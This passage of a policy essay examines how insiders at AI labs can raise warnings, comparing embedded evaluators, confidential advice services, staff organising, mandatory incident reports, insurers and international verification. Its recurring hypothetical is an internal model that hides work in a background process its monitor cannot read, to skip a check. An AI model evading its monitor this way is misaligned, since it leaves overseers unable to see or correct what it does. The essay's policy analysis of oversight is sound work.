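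California's SB 53 partly gets around them by requiring that reports made through a large developer's anonymous channel reach its directors. This is better than what Sugaoka had, but directors also have a stake in the company, and an employee who goes to the state's Attorney General instead may find nobody there with the expertise to judge the report.

The labs do worst on publicity and the power to compel. A lab chooses what to publish about an internal model, whereas anyone could look up the faults in a Bangladeshi factory. Publicity does seem to work on labs, since the news about OpenAI's models prompted Anthropic to look for intrusions by its own models.

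Clothing brands that signed the Accord had to accept terms that unions had helped to write, and the unions took two of those brands to arbitration. Usually no outside group can enforce a lab's voluntary promise in this way. When Google published its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, protesters and members of parliament could complain but had no contract to enforce. The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in September 2026 are also voluntary. SB 53 lets the state enforce a large developer's safety framework, but the penalties are small and the company writes the framework itself.

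By this comparison, the American labs fall somewhere between Responsible Care and the Accord. They have better reporting channels than most voluntary schemes, but no customer or union can impose a serious penalty on a lab that ignores reports.

### Chinese labs

There is much less evidence about employees in China's labs. The three Chinese labs in the Future of Life Institute's comparison scored at or near zero for their whistleblowing policies. Their engineers may still raise concerns with managers, party committees or regulators without outsiders knowing, as citizens of communist states often did.

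One apparent disclosure became public in July 2025, when an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted a long account on GitHub, an American code-sharing website. The author alleged that colleagues had passed off other companies' models as their own work. Huawei had already denied copying a competitor's model. The allegation was about dishonesty rather than safety, and nobody has confirmed the author's identity. But the decision to post anonymously on a foreign website suggests that the author had little confidence in the channels for raising complaints in China.

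Users have clearer rights under China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023. The rules require companies to set up a way for people to complain and let users report violations to the authorities. The pollution experiment gives some reason to expect complaints to get results, at least when they could spread on social media and accuse a company of breaking Beijing's rules. A complaint about a chatbot that gives children harmful advice would likely meet both conditions.

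The rules don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. An internal model is therefore outside the complaint system, and no public measurement shows what it is doing. Several Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which lets foreign researchers look for hazards the labs missed, but only after release.

The government's interest would also depend on the lab. If a small start-up skipped a safety test, Beijing might be glad to hear about it and could easily punish the company. A warning about a leading lab would be more awkward, because AI is a national priority and officials have staked money and reputations on it. If the model belonged to a secret military project, anyone who gave a warning would be accusing the central government. An engineer who understood the danger would then be in much the same position as Pasechnik, and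 would first have to work out what the project was for.

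## How warnings could reach labs the public cannot see

An engineer on a secret military project may have nobody they can safely tell about a danger. Staff at American labs have more ways to report one, and in the autumn of 2026 companies, nonprofits and legislators proposed several others. Applying each proposal to the same hypothetical hazard makes them easier to compare.

Suppose a lab in San Francisco uses an internal model to write code and run experiments for its next training run, while a smaller model monitors it by reading its logs. An engineer on the monitoring team finds that in 40 of the last 9,000 sessions, the internal model moved part of its work into a background process that the monitor doesn't read, apparently to skip a check that slowed its experiments. Nothing has left the lab's computers and nobody has been harmed. Within two weeks, twelve employees know: three on the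 monitoring team, six researchers who use the model, two managers and the executive in charge of research. The executive keeps the model running while the team works on a fix, because stopping it would delay the training run by a month.

The executive may be right, since the model may only have found a harmless shortcut. But a model that avoids its monitor to save time could also avoid it for other reasons, and the lab doesn't know what else the model did while unmonitored. Nobody outside the lab can question the decision unless one of the twelve tells someone outside about it.

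If each of the twelve people independently had a 5% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). If each had a 10% chance, it would be 72%. The real figures would probably be lower, because the twelve work together and would all see what happened to the first person who spoke. A security team looking for the source would also have only twelve people to investigate.

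### Evaluators inside the company

External evaluators could make it unnecessary for anyone to leak. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

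- technical controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

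These deadlines set when a company must hire an auditor but not what the auditor may see. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. In the example, an auditor who read the lab's written policies would find nothing wrong. An auditor who read 200 of the 9,000 sessions, chosen at random, would have about a 59% chance of picking at least one of the 40 with hidden work, but might not recognise it because the log doesn't show that work. Talking privately to one person on the monitoring team would be quicker and more reliable.

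Anthropic's agreement with METR allows such conversations. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly fair, since a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspections.

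Under these terms, the engineer in the example could describe the 40 sessions to a METR researcher without breaking any rule. METR could then ask for the logs and publish its view of the executive's decision, but it could not order the lab to stop using the model. It might also struggle to explain the problem if the evasion depended on the model's architecture, which is off limits, as are customer data and legally privileged information.

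Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Only METR is in the highest, and the others have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. One claim Apollo will test is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, which is the question in the example. Six Apollo staff will work on this and related questions for four months.

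An OpenAI engineer might still hesitate to talk to Apollo's assessors. OpenAI approves in advance which employees they can talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unapproved employee who disagrees with an executive therefore can't discuss it with the assessors privately. The assessors also can't read Slack, where they might have seen staff arguing about the problem.

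The terms also limit what Apollo could do with the engineer's information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish its results about internal-only models, and none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

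Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. These are only the first agreements, and they give outsiders more access than most had a year earlier. But the company dismissed three safety researchers in October after a dispute involving contact with outside evaluators, so its staff will probably interpret the rules on such contact cautiously.

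Evaluators may also withhold information to keep their access. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that when they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face intrusion, they considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

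Six evaluators at an assumed $500,000 a year each would cost $3 million, a small amount for a large lab. Who pays the evaluators matters more than the amount. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026, which makes it less dependent on any lab. Anthropic will pay its first announced evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

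### Confidential advice

Before telling anyone, the engineer may want to know whether the 40 sessions are as serious as she thinks. Her managers have already given their opinion, and asking a friend at another lab would reveal a secret. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) offers a free service for this. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, an insider submits a question containing no confidential information, anonymously, through Tor, software that hides a user's location. AIWI helps refine the question, finds independent experts who agree to keep it confidential, and passes their answers back. If the insider is still worried, AIWI can introduce lawyers, who can hear confidential details under legal privilege.

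The engineer would have to word her question carefully. If she asked about a model that avoided its monitor in 40 of 9,000 sessions, any of her eleven colleagues who heard of the question would know where it came from. AIWI tells people to imagine a knowledgeable teammate reading their question. She could instead ask what signs of a model avoiding its monitor should lead a lab to stop using the model, and apply the answer herself. This would be safer, but the experts couldn't tell her whether her particular case would worry them.

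The service is also slow, since gathering answers can take several weeks. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. It deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity, but *Launching Third Opinion*, the service's announcement, warns that a court could force AIWI to hand over any data it still has.

The service helps an engineer assess a hazard before deciding whether to speak up. It doesn't alert anyone in authority, and isn't meant to. An expert might explain that the behaviour is common and harmless, which would prevent a false alarm, or that it is alarming, which would give the engineer a better argument to take to the executive. A lab could support this at almost no cost by telling staff in writing that asking such questions doesn't breach their contracts.

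### Staff organisations

An executive can ignore one engineer much more easily than seven people she can't replace. Suppose all three members of the monitoring team and four researchers jointly ask her to stop using the model until the fix is ready. They reveal nothing to outsiders, but if they refused to work with the model, that would harm the training run more than a month's pause would.

A few organisations are trying to make such requests easier. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026. The coalition aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments, according to The Irish Times. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the coalition already helps interested employees and is studying other ways to organise.

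The blog post argues that these employees don't need a formal union. American labour law protects "concerted activity", which can involve as few as two workers, and a company may not fire people for organising or for striking over working conditions. The protection is weaker when the dispute is about a model's behaviour. The seven employees could plausibly claim that the size of the safety team is a working condition, but this would be harder to claim about the 40 sessions. The law also excludes supervisors, so the two managers in the example would have less protection than the people they manage. The post replies that a company would avoid firing a dozen top AI researchers even if the law allowed it, because they are so hard to replace, though this is less reassuring for engineers in more ordinary jobs.

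Collective pressure has a mixed record. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after thousands of its staff objected. In April 2026, according to Andrias's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, more than 600 employees asked the company to refuse classified military work, but Google reached a deal for such work anyway. Google DeepMind's British staff then voted to unionise, partly because of military uses of AI. They were the first employees of a frontier AI company to do so, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Andrias puts union membership in American professional and technical services at only 1.3%.

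Lovely also argues that researchers will lose this leverage as AI takes over their work. In the example, this could happen quickly. If the internal model can do most of the six researchers' work, the executive can do without them, and fewer people will read the logs.

Staff at several labs could in principle agree to refuse the same dangerous work. According to The Irish Times, companies fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break competition law, and the blog post claims that agreements between unions receive less scrutiny. But employees who discussed a specific hazard would share confidential information with a competitor's staff. The main drawbacks of organising are the time it takes and the loss of trust, since managers may share less with employees they see as opponents.

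### Reports that the law requires

A duty to report would make reporting the company's responsibility instead of the engineer's. California's SB 53 already requires labs to report a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The executive's lawyers could reasonably conclude that skipping a check doesn't meet that standard, and nobody outside the lab would know they had considered the question.

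A simpler rule would avoid much of this judgement. It could require a report whenever an internal model disables, avoids or misleads its monitor outside a test, however dangerous the company thinks the incident is. The lab would then have to report the 40 sessions to the state. If it didn't, all twelve employees would know of a violation, and California's general whistleblower law would protect those who reported it to the state.

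Congress may consider something similar. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only less strict state laws. The lab in the example would probably have to disclose its internal model before anything went wrong, so an official would at least know it existed.

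Publishing policies can also help. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR proposed that labs publish how they decide to train larger models and how they handle risks from internal use, without describing the models themselves. It also wanted much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so the public could be confident that labs were following these policies. If the lab in the example had published a rule to suspend any model that evades its monitor, the engineer could point to that rule instead of arguing that the model is dangerous.

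A broad duty to report would produce many trivial reports. If 20 companies each filed 50 a year and each report took an expert two days to assess, the agency would need about nine full-time experts to act on the warnings rather than just collect them. Those experts would have to understand the subject as well as the labs' own staff.

A state can also sue. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, as the one by Brooke Melton's family did with General Motors, but usually far too late to serve as an early warning.

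### Investors, customers and insurers

The Irish Times reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year. An American company that does this must publish a document describing its business and the material risks it faces, and investors can sue if the document is misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

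The lab's lawyers would probably deal with the 40 sessions by writing that the company's models "may" evade its controls. That wording might not protect the company from a lawsuit. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for presenting privacy problems as only a possibility after it had already found one. An investor who later learned about the 40 sessions could make a similar argument. But materiality concerns the value of the shares, so the document could omit a hazard that threatened other people much more than the company's profits.

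A share offering would also change the employees' position. Staff of listed companies have federal protection when they report what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays rewards. This could help the engineer if the lab had told investors that its monitoring covered everything its models do. Once employees can sell their shares, the company also has less to threaten them with. Before the offering, however, the twelve employees would probably feel a strong incentive to stay quiet, because an alarming disclosure could reduce the value of everyone's shares just before they could sell.

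Insurers have a reason to ask questions that investors don't. After a series of deadly boiler explosions in the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sold insurance together with regular inspections, because it had to pay when a boiler burst. An AI insurer could ask whether any internal model has evaded its monitor in the past year, and refuse to pay later claims if the lab lied. The engineer might be the one who has to answer. However, no insurer could cover the losses from a real catastrophe, so its financial incentive to prevent one is limited to what the policy would pay.

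Large customers could put the same question in their contracts. A lab's internal model may have written code or training data for the product a bank buys, even though the bank doesn't use that model itself. Customers could ask to be told of such incidents within days, and a lab that refused would risk losing their business. Customers would need to make this demand together, because a single bank can rarely dictate terms to a fast-growing lab.

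### Whistleblowing between countries

Governments that made an agreement about AI would face the same problem with each other. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no lab may use a model for AI research unless a working monitor covers everything the model does. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether the monitor works. In the example, only the twelve employees know that the monitor doesn't work.

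The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project before it finished the atomic bomb, considered a similar problem in nuclear disarmament. In the early 1990s he proposed "societal verification" as a supplement to inspections and satellites. Every country that signed a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would have to pass a law giving its citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority. A government planning to cheat would then have to worry that any scientist or technician it needed might report it.

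Governments have treated people who reveal secret weapons work harshly. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at an Israeli nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Vladimir Pasechnik had to seek asylum before revealing part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Israel had signed no treaty of the kind Rotblat imagined, so Vanunu's case doesn't test his proposal, but a government that broke such a treaty might well also ignore its own law protecting informants.

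Recent work on AI agreements gives whistleblowers a supporting role. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes them among ten ways of detecting secret training runs or data centres. Others include remote sensing and energy monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. Three use security features in AI chips or devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. The idea is that a country might defeat one approach but would find it much harder to defeat all six.

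Whistleblowing should work best against violations that involve many people. If each participant had a 1% chance of reporting, a secret data centre with 300 staff would have a 95% chance of producing at least one report, compared with 11% for a group of twelve employees. Chips could reveal how much computing a lab used, but probably not that a model had avoided its monitor. An agreement about the behaviour of internal models would therefore depend on reports from a few people who might face charges of spying.

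### The companies' case for secrecy

A lab has serious reasons to keep outsiders away, starting with theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product of an enormous investment and can remove the model's safeguards, and the lab can't take the copy back. Every extra person or laptop with access gives thieves another target. A modestly sized nonprofit can't spend as much on security as a large company, and intelligence agencies would know this. METR has disclosed that attackers stole a key to some public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

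Trade secrets are even harder to protect, because even an idea that took a year to find can be passed on in a short conversation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the labs worry that embedded evaluators could take such ideas to competitors. Companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. A leak might also increase the total danger if a careless competitor learned how to build a more capable model without learning what had gone wrong with it.

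Some warnings are dangerous to publish. A precise account of how a model avoided its monitor would help other people build models that do the same, and future models could learn the method from the published text. A lab that found a new route to a biological weapon would be reckless to publish it to prove that the hazard was real.

Finally, people are more honest when they aren't writing for an audience. The monitoring engineer may have typed "this terrifies me" in a chat at midnight and changed her mind by morning. If staff expect such messages to appear in an evaluator's report, a lawsuit or a share prospectus, they will stop writing them, and managers will lose the frank objections that let them catch mistakes early. A lab that admits evaluators voluntarily could then know less about its own hazards than one that doesn't.

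### Replies to the case for secrecy

These arguments mostly concern what an outsider may take away or publish. They are much weaker as reasons for keeping the hazard from everyone outside the company. Without revealing any weights, design or recipe, the engineer could say in one sentence that the model avoided its monitor in 40 of 9,000 sessions and that the lab is still using it.

Someone needs the details to check whether the warning is true, but that person can be required to keep them confidential. Bank inspectors read private accounts without publishing them. An official with security clearance could examine the logs on the lab's own computers and bring in specialists if needed, while the public received only the conclusion. Evaluators can also limit the information they hold. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes requiring physical security keys and approved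 devices, and restricting each researcher to records from models they are authorised to see.

An agency that receives warnings about AI labs in confidence can fail to act on them, as the American nuclear regulator did with warnings about the fuel practice at Millstone. To guard against this, the agency could publish how many warnings it received, how many it confirmed and how many led a lab to change something, none of which would reveal a trade secret.

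Model architecture is the hardest case. Reuters' sources said the information a lab regards as its most valuable property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. If a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning out of sight, the design may determine whether any monitor can work. A compromise might be to let evaluators measure how much of the reasoning a monitor can read, without telling them how the design works. This would probably be enough to identify the problem, though perhaps not to show how to fix it.

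The need for candour is a better reason to keep opinions confidential than to withhold facts. A rule could keep informal discussion confidential while giving evaluators the test results, the logs and a record of who decided what. Aviation has a similar arrangement. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential safety reports from American pilots and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Pilots have filed many reports under these rules, so confidentiality can encourage people to report mistakes to outsiders as well as to hide them.

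### Comparing the proposals

The table applies each proposal to the twelve-employee example.

| Proposal | Someone notices | Someone speaks | The receiver believes it | The receiver can act | Does it need a law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with access like an employee's | Helps, if they can read logs | Helps a lot, if staff can talk to them privately | Strong, because they can check | Can publish, but not stop the model | No, but without one the lab can withdraw access |
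| Third Opinion | Helps the engineer interpret what she saw | Helps a little | Experts hear only a general question | No | No |
| Staff organisations | No effect | Helps, because nobody speaks alone | Strong among colleagues, uncertain with executives | Yes, if the staff are hard to replace | No, though labour law helps |
| Mandatory incident reports | Little effect | Helps, because silence becomes a violation | Depends on the agency's expertise | Only if the law provides the power | Yes |
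| Investors, customers and insurers | Insurers might ask | Helps if the lab has misled investors | Weak without documents | Can withhold money | Partly; existing law covers share offerings |
| Reports under an international agreement | No effect | Very risky without asylum | Depends on other evidence | Other governments can respond | Yes, and a treaty |

Most of the proposals help people raise warnings, but few give anyone the power to stop the model. In the example, the executive who has that power already knows about the hazard. Evaluators and colleagues can pressure her, but only a law could let an official overrule her without the company's agreement.

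A lab could voluntarily let evaluators talk to any employee in private and publish without approval. It could also tell staff that they may consult lawyers and services such as Third Opinion, and report to the board committee every case in which a model evades its monitor. These steps would cost little compared with a training run. A law would be needed to bind labs that refuse, to protect employees who go to an evaluator without the company's permission, and to require reports that a company would rather not make.

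A contract could serve some of the same purposes before a law exists. The clothing brands in Bangladesh signed an agreement that unions could enforce through arbitration. A lab could sign a similar agreement with its evaluator, guaranteeing the evaluator access for several years and requiring the lab to suspend any internal model that evaded its monitor until the evaluator had seen the logs. If the executive refused, the evaluator could take the company to arbitration. The arbitrator would need the power to rule within days, because the training run would be over in a few months.
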